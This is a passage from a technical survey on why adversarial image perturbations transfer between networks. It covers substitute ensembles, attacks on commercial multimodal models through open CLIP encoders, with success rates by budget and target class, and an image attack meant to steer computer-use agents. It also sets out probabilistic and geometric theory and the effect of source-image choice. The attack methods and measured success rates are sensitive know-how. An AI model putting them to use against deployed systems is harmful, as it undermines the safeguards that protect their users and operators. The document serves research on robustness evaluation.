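Transfer depends on how networks were trained as well as on their architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports weak transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained networks that have the same architecture, and stronger transfer between adversarially trained networks with different ones. The paper used only one substitute at a time, but one was enough in an experiment on purifiers, which are defences that clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Examples made through one diffusion-based purifier got past eight other purifiers 80.4% of the time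 on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. All the systems had the same classifier behind the purifier, which may have made transfer easier. Even so, the result suggests that one substitute similar to the target can work better than several dissimilar ones.

The paper also warns that large budgets can exaggerate transfer. An untargeted attack at 16/255 may damage an image enough to confuse many networks, even if they share no particular weakness. It proposes using a smaller budget or requiring the attack to produce a chosen label. Doing both leaves little transfer to measure, because most of the paper's targeted attacks at 4/255 had success rates of nearly 0%.

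### Targets with different data and labels

Most tests of transfer use substitutes and targets trained on the same images and the same set of labels. A real attacker might not know either the images or the labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, measured how much sharing images and labels helps the attack. They downloaded about two million images from services such as Flickr and Google's image search, and trained substitutes on a cleaned selection covering up to 25 classes. They then trained a generator to fool those substitutes. The generator is a network that turns random noise into perturbations meant to work on any image. The targets were three networks trained on ImageNet.

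The next table compares these attacks with attacks whose substitutes were trained on the same data and the same 1,000 labels as the targets. The figures are drops in the targets' accuracy.

| Substitutes | Other data, 25 classes | Same data, same 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1% | 71.9% |

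Sharing data and labels added between 4 and 14 percentage points, but most of the effect remained without it. The two columns differ in both the number of classes and the images, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from each.

The number of classes also had a large effect. With substitutes trained to distinguish only two classes, the average drop was 20.5% for one substitute, 23.0% for two and 33.6% for three. With three substitutes trained on 25 classes, it was 53.9%. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a network with few classes can classify images using uninteresting details, so an attacker would have less to learn from that network.

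Jalwana and colleagues also did the reverse, attacking ImageNet networks and testing on the networks they had trained themselves. Extra substitutes helped less predictably here. Against two-class targets, using two substitutes instead of one slightly lowered the average drop, from 30.1% to 29.3%. Against 25-class targets, three substitutes produced a drop of 27.3%, while the two groups of four produced drops of 58.3% and 59.3%.

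The ImageNet targets were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, and every substitute except DenseNet-121 came from one of the same architecture families. An outsider might not have this advantage, and a target that differed from the substitutes in both architecture and training data might well be harder to fool.

### Current multimodal models

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, are the hardest targets in recent work. Their developers often keep the weights secret, so attackers substitute open image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that represents its content. They usually use CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. The attacker changes a source image until several encoders represent it much as they represent a chosen target image or class, then asks the commercial model to describe the altered image.

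An example succeeds here if another language model judges that the description fits the target. The encoders are not used to predict labels, so no step corresponds exactly to the rule "fools all $k$ substitutes". The results therefore concern examples that were built against several networks but not filtered for success on each one.

Liu and colleagues (2024) used 12 CLIP encoders as substitutes and nine multimodal models as targets, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how often each model's descriptions mentioned the target class, starting with the model that was hardest to fool.

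| Target class | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40–75% | 88–99% |
| Bird | 38–69% | 80–97% |
| Ship | 35–65% | 79–92% |
| Deer | 29–52% | 74–92% |
| Car | 16–28% | 42–55% |

The choice of target class mattered more than the choice of model. With the smaller budget, the highest success rate on any model for the target "car" was below the lowest for the target "cat". A single success rate for "GPT-4o" or "12 substitutes" would hide this difference.

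Doubling the budget raised success in every case but made the result harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues remark that as the budget grows to 16/255 and beyond, the source image matters less and the attack becomes a way of generating a picture of the target. A model that mentions a cat may then be describing something partly present in the image. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, under which an image fails if the description mentions noise, poor quality or alteration. Success rates at 8/255 were about ten points lower under this measure.

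Two studies from the autumn of 2026 repeated this kind of test on newer models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built targeted examples against three CLIP encoders and tried them on 24 multimodal models. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the average success rate was 77.1% on the ten commercial models and 81.7% on the other fourteen. Success rates on individual models ranged from 49.2% for Seed 2.0 to 95.5% for LLaVA v1.6.

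Success again fell sharply as the budget shrank. On six of the commercial models, average success was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. For Kimi K2.5, success fell from 79.7% at the largest budget to 25.0% at the smallest.

Nie and colleagues also varied the number of substitute encoders. On the same six models, the average success rate was 60.0% with one encoder, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. The fourth encoder had the same architecture as one of the first three and the same source of training data as another, which may be why it added so little. The attack method mattered at least as much as the number of encoders. With one encoder, the new attack did better than an earlier method, FOA-Attack, did with three (46.2%).

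In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a more varied set of five substitutes: three CLIP encoders, the image network DINOv2 and a small multimodal model. In August 2026 they tested their attack and an earlier one, MPCAttack, on five recent commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of source and target images.

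| Target model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Both attacks used the same substitute models and a perturbation budget of 16/255. MPCAttack succeeded more than twice as often on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash as on any of the GPT-5.6 models, so testing it on one company's models would have given a poor estimate of its success rate on another's. The gap was smaller with the newer attack, so part of it came from the attack method rather than a fixed difference in the models' robustness.

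Jia and colleagues also gave two older attacks, COA and AnyAttack, the same five substitutes and the same budget. On six slightly earlier commercial models, COA succeeded 0.1% of the time and AnyAttack 0.6%, compared with 75.0% for the new attack. Using several substitutes is therefore not enough by itself. The averages don't show why the older attacks failed. Their images may have matched the target on all five substitutes but failed to transfer, or they may never have matched it on the substitutes.

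Attacks also succeed less often if the target cleans its inputs. In a test with 100 pairs of images, Jia and colleagues applied six such defences, including JPEG compression and a filter that smooths each pixel using its neighbours. Their attack's average success on the six earlier models fell from 85.5% without a defence to 68.8% with one.

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) reports a clear null result on proprietary models for an attack with a different goal, which is to steer the choices of AI agents that operate a computer. An image was optimised against three open multimodal models together (Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL) and then tested on the proprietary models. The rate at which agents selected the attacker's preferred option stayed close to the rate with the unaltered image. Without this baseline, the attack could have seemed to work, because agents sometimes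 pick that option anyway. The optimised image did transfer to fine-tuned versions of the three open models, which are closely related to the originals.

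## Why should success on several networks predict success on the next?

Success on several networks predicts success on another only if some adversarial examples fool more networks than others. A simple probability model shows how strongly past successes predict the next one under different assumptions.

### A model with one number per example

Let $p$ be an adversarial example's strength, meaning its chance of fooling a network drawn at random from a population. Suppose $p$ is uniformly distributed across examples, so values near 0.1 are as common as values near 0.5 or 0.9. A researcher draws $k$ networks independently and keeps the examples that fool all of them.

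An example passes this filter with probability $p^k$, and it passes and then fools one more network with probability $p^{k+1}$. Averaging both over all examples gives the chance that a survivor fools the next network:

$$\Pr(\text{fools the next} \mid \text{fooled } k) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{k+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{k}\,dp} = \frac{1/(k+2)}{1/(k+1)} = \frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

| Networks fooled so far | Share of examples that survive | Chance of fooling the next network |
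|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% |
| 10 | 9% | 92% |

The surviving examples do better because the filter removes weak examples faster, not because any example becomes stronger. An example that fools each network with probability $p = 0.2$ fools all three 0.8% of the time, while one with $p = 0.9$ does so 73% of the time. The formula is Laplace's rule of succession.

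The chance of success starts at the mean of $p$, and one success raises it by the variance of $p$ divided by the mean, whatever the distribution. If every example had the same $p$, the variance would be zero and one success would not change the chance of the next. A uniform $p$ has a standard deviation of 0.29, but Katzir and Elovici measured only 0.18 across their altered digits. With that spread and a mean of 50%, one success would raise the chance to 56%, compared with 67% for a uniform $p$.

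A low average success rate also lowers the chance that a selected example fools the next network. Suppose most examples are weak, so that the probability $p$ of fooling a network has a density proportional to $(1-p)^8$ and a mean of 10%. An example that has fooled three networks then has only a 31% chance of fooling a fourth. Targeted attacks, which usually transfer poorly, are probably closer to this case than to the uniform one.

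The model also assumes that the networks are separate draws. If the three substitutes were copies of one network, an example would fool all of them or none, so fooling all three would count as one success, and the chance of fooling the next network would be 2/3 instead of 4/5. The model covers only examples selected by testing them on the substitutes, not examples built with the substitutes' gradients.

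### Features that many networks learn

Why would some examples fool more networks than others? One answer is that networks trained for the same task learn many of the same patterns, including patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

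$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\, g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, g(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn to use both robust and non-robust features. A perturbation that reverses a non-robust feature will push every network that relies on that feature towards the wrong answer.

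To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random class for each training image in CIFAR-10 and perturbed the image until an ordinary network gave it that class. They then changed the image's label to match, so a slightly altered image of a dog might be labeled "cat". The new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified unaltered test images well. Only the perturbations connected the training images to their new labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs.

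In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they used an ordinary network to choose the features, training produced good accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data.

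On this account, an example that reverses a widely used feature has a high $p$, and one that exploits an accident of a single training run has a low $p$. Both kinds exist. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features. Testing on several networks should remove many such examples. But the two experiments didn't measure how common each kind is, so their results don't show how much filtering would help.

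An attack can even exploit shared features without using a network. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, took MNIST images of 3s and 7s and computed the average image of each digit. They then shifted every test image by a fixed distance in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The true digits remained obvious, though some images showed a faint ghost of the other digit. All four models they tested became less accurate:

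| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the shift removed most of three models' ability to tell the digits apart. The convolutional network was less affected. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such shifts must fool a model on some inputs if its internal features roughly preserve the direction between the class averages, a condition the convolutional network did not meet.

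Attacks on many photograph classifiers at once also seem to find features that the classifiers share. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that their perturbations looked more like the target class as they added substitutes. With 64 substitutes and a very large budget of 64/255, the images showed fur for cats and antlers for deer. Unlike the hidden patterns in the CIFAR-10 experiment, these features are visible to people, but they would still help an example transfer.

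### Overlapping directions and nearby boundaries

Transfer also has a geometric explanation. An image of 784 pixels can change in 784 perpendicular directions, and many of them may lead to a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many such directions two networks share, using perturbations of length 5, or about 0.18 per pixel (root mean square).

An average of 44 perpendicular perturbations fooled the first of two fully connected networks, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 perpendicular perturbations transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. The number of perpendicular perturbations also differed between digits, exceeding 200 for the most vulnerable ones. This variation is another reason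 to expect $p$ to depend on the source image as well as on the perturbation.

The networks' decision boundaries were also close together. In the direction of an attack on a fully connected network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input. A second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first network's, or 0.63 if the second network was adversarially trained. A perturbation of length 5 goes far past both boundaries.

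Larger networks show a similar pattern, though the evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues (2016) mapped the labels that five networks gave as a photograph of an anemone fish was altered along VGG-16's gradient and along one random direction. The regions where the networks still gave the correct label had much the same outline. Along the gradient, the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange". Further away their labels differed, which may help explain why a specific wrong label transfers less often than misclassification in general. A second plot used a targeted perturbation built on the four networks other than ResNet-101. Those four gave the target label in similar regions, while ResNet-101 gave it in a much smaller one. Each plot covers one photograph and one two-dimensional slice of a space with many thousands of dimensions.

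These aligned boundaries are compatible with the finding that the five networks' gradients were almost perpendicular, because a perturbation doesn't have to follow a network's gradient to fool it. If the cosine similarity between a direction and the gradient is α, a small step in that direction raises the loss α times as fast as a step along the gradient. As many as $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can have a similarity of at least α, so 25 such directions can each raise the loss a fifth as fast as the gradient does. A longer step can make up for the slower rise.

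By the same geometry, an ensemble attack can succeed even if the networks share no weakness. If four networks have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the average of those gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of them. A perturbation in that direction could therefore fool all four networks for unrelated reasons and might have no effect on a fifth.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a mark to two central pixels of every image. In 3s, one of these pixels was positive and the other negative, while in 7s both had the same sign. This mark predicts the digit perfectly, but a linear model can't use it because neither pixel is informative alone.

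After training on the marked images, the linear model was still vulnerable to ordinary perturbations, and the quadratic model was vulnerable to changes in the two pixels. Neither attack transferred to the other model. An image could fool both models only if it combined the two perturbations. Such an image would pass a rule that requires fooling both, but a third model that relied on something else might well classify it correctly. The mark is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real datasets contain anything similar.

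### From the substitutes to the whole population

The simple model leaves out optimisation, which is central to the theory by Yao and colleagues. They compare the average loss of an altered image $x$ over all networks in a population with its average over the $N$ substitutes:

$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad L_E(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x), y)$$

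Here θ stands for a network's weights, and drawing θ at random means drawing a network. Statisticians call $L_P$ the population risk and $L_E$ the empirical risk. The maker wants an image with a high $L_P$ but can only measure $L_E$. Let $x^*$ be the image within the budget that has the highest $L_P$. The *transferability error* of $x$ is how far it falls short:

$$\text{TE}(x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x)$$

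Suppose the maker finds the image with the highest $L_E$. That image does at least as well as $x^*$ on the substitutes, so it can do worse on the population only if $L_E$ is higher than $L_P$ for that image or lower than $L_P$ for $x^*$. Each of these two errors is at most the largest gap between $L_E$ and $L_P$ for any input, so the transferability error is at most twice that gap.

With a squared loss, Yao and colleagues split the error into parts. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average output of all networks in the population:

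$$\text{TE}(x) = L_P(x^*) - \underbrace{(\bar f(x) - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta\, f_\theta(x)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Vulnerability is high when the image moves the average output far from the true label, and diversity is high when the networks' outputs differ. Since both are subtracted, Yao and colleagues advise choosing substitutes that are strong and diverse, but they say maximising both at once isn't feasible.

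But more diversity in this formula can mean fewer fooled networks. Suppose the true label is +1 and a network is wrong when its output is negative. If every network outputs −0.5, all of them are wrong and the average loss is 2.25. If half output −1.5 and half output +0.5, the average output is still −0.5, but the variance is now 1, which raises the average loss to 3.25. The transferability error has fallen, although only half of the networks are wrong. The formula also describes how the whole population responds to a given image, so it isn't a direct guide to choosing substitutes.

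### An upper bound and the price of dependence

A second theorem bears more directly on that choice. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{TE}(x) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{\,2+1/\gamma}\, H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

The largest possible loss is β, α is any number above 1, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The term $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how easily an input can fit an arbitrary pattern of substitutes. Suppose each substitute is labeled plus or minus by a coin flip. If, for almost any pattern of labels, some input has a high loss on the pluses and a low loss on the minuses, then success on the chosen substitutes is weak evidence of success on another network. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that the upper bound on this term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and is lower when the networks have smaller weights.

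The term $H_\alpha$ measures dependence among the substitutes by comparing how they were drawn with independent draws from the same population. It equals 1 if they were drawn independently and is larger otherwise.

The theorem shows which changes should help, but its bound is too loose to predict success rates. For independent networks with a maximum loss of 1, α = 2 and δ = 5%, the square-root term alone is about 6.5 with four substitutes, although the transferability error can't exceed 1. That term falls below 1 only with 171 or more substitutes.

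Exact copies show why dependence matters. Suppose each network could be any of $t$ equally likely versions, and the $N$ substitutes are all copies of one. With α = 2, $H_\alpha$ is then $t^{N-1}$, which grows fast enough to cancel the benefit of dividing by $N$, so the square root approaches $\beta\sqrt{18 \ln t}$ instead of zero. This agrees with the simple model, in which copies count as one network. Yao and colleagues illustrate dependence with a core group of networks and draw the rest at random from that core. They conclude that the square root still shrinks to zero if the core grows slowly enough. That conclusion doesn't fit copied networks, because a core of one network provides only as much evidence as one network, however many copies are drawn from it.

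Even independently drawn networks would tend to get the same easy images right and the same difficult ones wrong. Yao and colleagues cite this pattern among networks trained on similar tasks to argue that substitutes aren't independent, but the pattern alone doesn't establish that. In the simple model with a uniform $p$, two independent networks are both fooled or both correct on 2/3 of the examples, compared with 1/2 if $p$ were 0.5 for every example. That agreement makes success on some networks informative about the next. Past successes are less informative when the substitutes resemble one another more than two random members of the population do, for example because they all started from the same pretrained weights. Errors overlap in both cases, so the overlap alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

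### A test with 54 networks

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks, half fully connected and half convolutional, on each of three image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of layers, how they transformed the training images, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The target was a separately trained ResNet-18.

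In the first experiment, a momentum attack ran for 20 steps. The success rate and the loss, which measures vulnerability, rose together on all three datasets. The variance of the networks' outputs, which measures diversity, was about a tenth of the loss, so vulnerability accounted for far more of the result than diversity did. In a second experiment, the success rate rose as the number of substitute networks increased to as many as 18. On CIFAR-10, diversity was only about a hundredth of vulnerability. It sometimes fell as the success rate rose.

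A varied set of substitutes may still be useful. Low variance means that the networks gave similar outputs for the finished images, and a successful attack on varied networks may produce that result. The second experiment also started with fully connected networks and added convolutional ones later, so the number and variety of substitutes changed together.

The results partly supported the advice about smaller weights. When Yao and colleagues capped the size of the weights, the moderate cap produced the strongest attack. Average accuracy under attack was 77.9% with that cap, compared with 80.5% with the loosest and 92.1% with the tightest.

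### How quickly should more substitutes help?

Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a different theorem, about what happens as the number of substitutes $T$ grows without limit. It concerns targeted attacks, where a lower loss is better for the attacker. Let $\hat x$ be the best image for the $T$ substitutes and $x^*$ the best image for the population. If the networks are independent draws and $\hat x$ approaches $x^*$, then

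$$\lVert \hat x - x^* \rVert \;\text{shrinks like}\; \frac{1}{\sqrt T}, \qquad L_P(\hat x) - L_P(x^*) \;\text{shrinks like}\; \frac{1}{T}$$

The first rate is the usual one for averages of independent measurements. At $x^*$ the population's gradient is zero, but the average gradient of $T$ networks differs from zero by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, and this shifts the best image by a proportional distance. The second rate is faster because the loss is flat near its minimum, so a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. Going from 4 substitutes to 16 would halve the distance and cut the excess loss to a quarter.

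Real attacks depart from these assumptions. Liu and colleagues say that their networks aren't strictly independent, since all are public models trained on ImageNet. They describe the theorem as a sign of convergence that isn't directly related to their measurements, so it doesn't explain the logarithmic formula for success rates. The proof also assumes that the gradient at the best image is zero, which may not be true when the perturbation budget prevents further changes to the image.

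The theorem may also apply only to far larger groups of substitutes. In a version for the standard cross-entropy loss, the excess loss is about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image and $T$ is the number of substitutes. The photographs had 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, so with 64 substitutes the formula gives nearly 1,200, while the losses in the experiments usually lay between 0 and 10.

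Even perfect convergence wouldn't guarantee success, because the attack converges to the best image that the budget allows. That image won't fool most of the population of networks if no perturbation within the budget can.

### When the next network comes from another population

These arguments all assume that the next network, the target, comes from the same population as the substitutes. If it comes from a different population, an example has a probability $p$ of fooling a network like the substitutes and a separate probability $q$ of fooling a network like the target. Success on the substitutes then predicts success on the target only to the extent that examples with a high $p$ also tend to have a high $q$.

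Suppose an example has chance $p$ of fooling a network from the first population and chance $q$ of fooling one from the target's population, and that both chances are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For half of the examples $q$ equals $p$, perhaps because they exploit features that both populations use, and for the other half $q$ is unrelated to $p$. After an example fools three substitutes from the first population, its chance of fooling the target is half of 80% plus half of 50%, or 65%. Fooling more substitutes from that population can never raise this chance above 75%. The gap between success on the two populations can be much larger in practice, as it was between convolutional networks and transformers in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

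Yao and colleagues extend their bound to targets of a different kind by redefining the population to include both the substitutes and the target, for instance as all networks with a low error rate. But the theorem still assumes that the substitutes are sampled from that population, and four convolutional networks are not a representative sample of all accurate networks.

The way a network was trained can also define a population. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measured how similar networks are in which parts of an image they are sensitive to attack. Similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained networks, but near zero when at least one of the two was an ordinary network. Between adversarially trained networks, a plain attack transferred about as well as one designed for transfer, so the similarity of the networks may have mattered more than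 the attack method.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. For the study, 36 architectures were adversarially trained with the same procedure. However, in one of the main comparisons, all the target networks were adversarially trained too, so some of the advantage there may come from the source and target networks having been trained in a similar way.

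Which networks belong to the same population may even depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on networks that detect faked images. Transfer depended more on a shared backbone (the main body of the network) for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other. The paper therefore warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between substitute and target rather than a robust target.

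## In what sense are the selected examples strong?

An adversarial example may count as strong for at least four reasons:

- It fools many networks.
- It fools a network by a wide margin, meaning that the wrong label's logit is far above the true label's.
- It needs little change to the source image.
- It comes close to the worst case for one given network, so that hardly any other perturbation within the budget would raise that network's loss further.

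A selection rule such as "fools all five" checks only how many networks an example fools. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two standard attacks with other aims. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps to raise the loss as far as possible within a fixed perturbation budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

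### One image, three networks

Suppose an image has two pixels, and three linear networks A, B and C each compute a score that is positive when the answer is right. If a perturbation changes the pixels by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the scores are

$$s_A = 0.9 - d_1 - 3d_2, \qquad s_B = 0.9 - d_1 + 3d_2, \qquad s_C = 0.9 - d_1$$

The budget lets each pixel change by at most 1.

| Perturbation $(d_1, d_2)$ | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Networks fooled |
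|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3 |
| (0, 0.31) | −0.03 | 1.83 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −3.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 2 |

The perturbation (1, 0) fools all three networks and would pass the strictest selection rule, but it uses the whole budget and succeeds by only 0.1 on each network. It is the worst case for C, because no allowed perturbation lowers C's score further. A's score falls much further under (1, 1), which is the worst case for A. But (1, 1) raises B's score from 0.9 on the source image to 2.9, which moves B further from an error. The perturbation (0, 0.31) needs less than a third of the budget but fools only A.

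In practice, too, fooling one network thoroughly can conflict with fooling many. In the momentum experiments by Dong and colleagues, ten ordinary small steps transferred less often than one large step. But the two goals don't always conflict. *StyleAT* (2026) tested a face recognition attack called DiffPrivate with different numbers of steps and divided its success rate on other networks by its success rate on the network under attack. This ratio was highest at 70 steps, which also worked best on the network under attack.

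### Perturbation or source image?

When an altered photograph fools several networks, the perturbation may be unusually effective, or the photograph may have been close to being misclassified before it was altered. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues studied this in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), using seven ImageNet networks. Five were convolutional (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two were vision transformers (ViT-B and the larger ViT-L). The study used only the 19,025 images that all seven networks classified correctly, about 38% of ImageNet's validation set.

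The researchers attacked each image on each network with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the momentum attack. PGD and the momentum attack ran for 50 steps with a budget of 38/255, nearly five times the common 8/255. At every step, the researchers tested the altered image on the other six networks, and for each network they saved the least-changed version that fooled it. These transfer rates are somewhat higher than an attacker without access to the target would achieve, because that attacker wouldn't know at which step to stop.

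Seven networks make 42 pairs of source and target, so one image could transfer up to 42 times per attack. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times. Images that transferred more often tended to need smaller perturbations, though the correlation was mild.

The researchers then tried non-adversarial changes within the same budget of 38/255, adding two kinds of random noise and making the whole image lighter or darker. These changes made at least one of the seven networks misclassify 9,615 of the 19,025 images, just over half. Errors were likely because the test tried up to 11 samples of Gaussian noise and every brightness shift of up to 38 levels, and a single error by any network was enough to count an image as *fragile*. Still, the PGD examples made from fragile images transferred far more often than those made from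 the other 9,410.

Random noise should rarely change a network's answer. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that where the decision boundary is roughly flat, the share of random perturbations that cross it shrinks exponentially with the number of values in the image. In a linear network with equally large weights for all 150,528 values in these images, an attack moves the score √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far as typical noise of the same size. If noise changes the answer for an image, a far smaller attack could probably change it too.

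### Ranking images before attacking them

Testing every image on 42 pairs of networks is expensive, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a way to identify fragile images from a network's output on the unaltered photograph. One simple measure that worked fairly well is the ratio of the second-largest predicted probability to the largest:

$$Q = \frac{p_{\text{second}}}{p_{\text{first}}} = e^{-(z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{second}})}$$

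Here $z$ stands for the logits. If a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.60 for "husky" and 0.30 for "malamute", $Q$ is 0.5. If it gives 0.95 and 0.01, $Q$ is about 0.01. A high $Q$ means the right label is only slightly ahead. Across the three attacks, $Q$ had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.58 with the number of transfers and −0.54 to −0.66 with the size of the perturbation needed.

The next table shows how often PGD examples transferred for all images, for the tenth with the lowest $Q$ and for the tenth with the highest. The rates are averages over random samples of 1,000 images.

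| Made on → tested on | All images | Lowest $Q$ (hardest tenth) | Highest $Q$ (easiest tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 44.7% | 27.5% | 72.8% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 7.4% | 69.2% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 5.6% | 94.0% |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2% | 1.7% | 88.2% |

Within each row, the attack and both networks are the same, so the differences come from the source images. AlexNet would look extremely vulnerable to these examples if it were tested only on the easiest tenth, and almost immune if it were tested only on the hardest tenth.

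The method of attack also matters. For examples transferred from ViT-L to AlexNet, the momentum attack raised the success rate on the hardest tenth from 1.7% to 80.6%, with perturbations nearly three times as long. The Carlini–Wagner attack was set to put a wrong label 20 logits ahead of every other label on the substitute, which would make that label about 485 million times as probable as any other. But its examples transferred from ViT-L to ViT-B only 26.7% of the time, compared with 67.2% for PGD. Its perturbations were less than half as long as PGD's, and aiming for a wide margin on the substitute did not make up for their small size on the target.

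Ozbulak and colleagues also tested how much results depend on which images are chosen. They drew 1,000 images at random, measured the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report differences of up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates, but their table for AlexNet to SqueezeNet shows a difference of 13.6 points.

These gaps are less alarming than they sound because they compare the two most extreme results out of 10,000. From ViT-B to ViT-L, the average was 44.7% and the gap was 12.5 points. The standard error there for a sample of 1,000 is about 1.5 points, so chance alone should separate the extremes by about 12 points. Two researchers who each drew one random sample would get results within about four points of each other 95% of the time. Random sampling is therefore a much smaller problem than a procedure that favours fragile images, such as keeping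 only the examples that fool several networks.

### Are the same images weak on every network?

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) define strength as a property of the source image. An image is *attackable* on a network if a perturbation smaller than a strict threshold changes the network's answer, and *universally attackable* if this holds for every network in a group. This is close to the rule "fools all $k$ substitutes", except that each network may need a different perturbation.

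Researchers measured the smallest successful perturbation for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images on three networks, and held out a fourth. Their detection scores imply that fewer than 1% of the test images were attackable on the held-out network but on none of the other three. The ranking of images by the size of the perturbation needed also changed little with the attack method, with rank correlations of at least 0.82 between the fast gradient sign method and other attacks.

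The experiment also shows a limit of measures such as $Q$. Raina and Gales trained small detectors on the networks' internal representations and compared their accuracy with that of plain confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. For images that were easy to attack on all the networks, the detectors scored 0.831 on CIFAR-100 and confidence scored almost the same, 0.827. For images that resisted attack on all the networks, the detectors scored 0.565 and confidence only 0.074. High confidence is therefore a poor sign that an image is far from the decision boundary. Ozbulak and colleagues likewise found $Q$ more reliable for identifying easy images than hard ones.

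The perturbation still matters. Katzir and Elovici's perturbations of each digit differed little in how many networks they fooled, but they all came from the same substitute. The large gains from momentum show that a better method can turn many resistant images into successful examples.

Fragile images may also lead to fairly harmless errors. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined the wrong labels given to PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples made from the same 19,025 images. In 71% of successful transfers, the new label was already among the five most probable for the source image. About 85% of the successful examples made from photographs of dogs and their relatives received the label of another animal in that group. A rule that accepts any wrong label counts these errors as full successes, even though a person might also confuse the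 two animals.

### Why surviving the test doesn't show robustness

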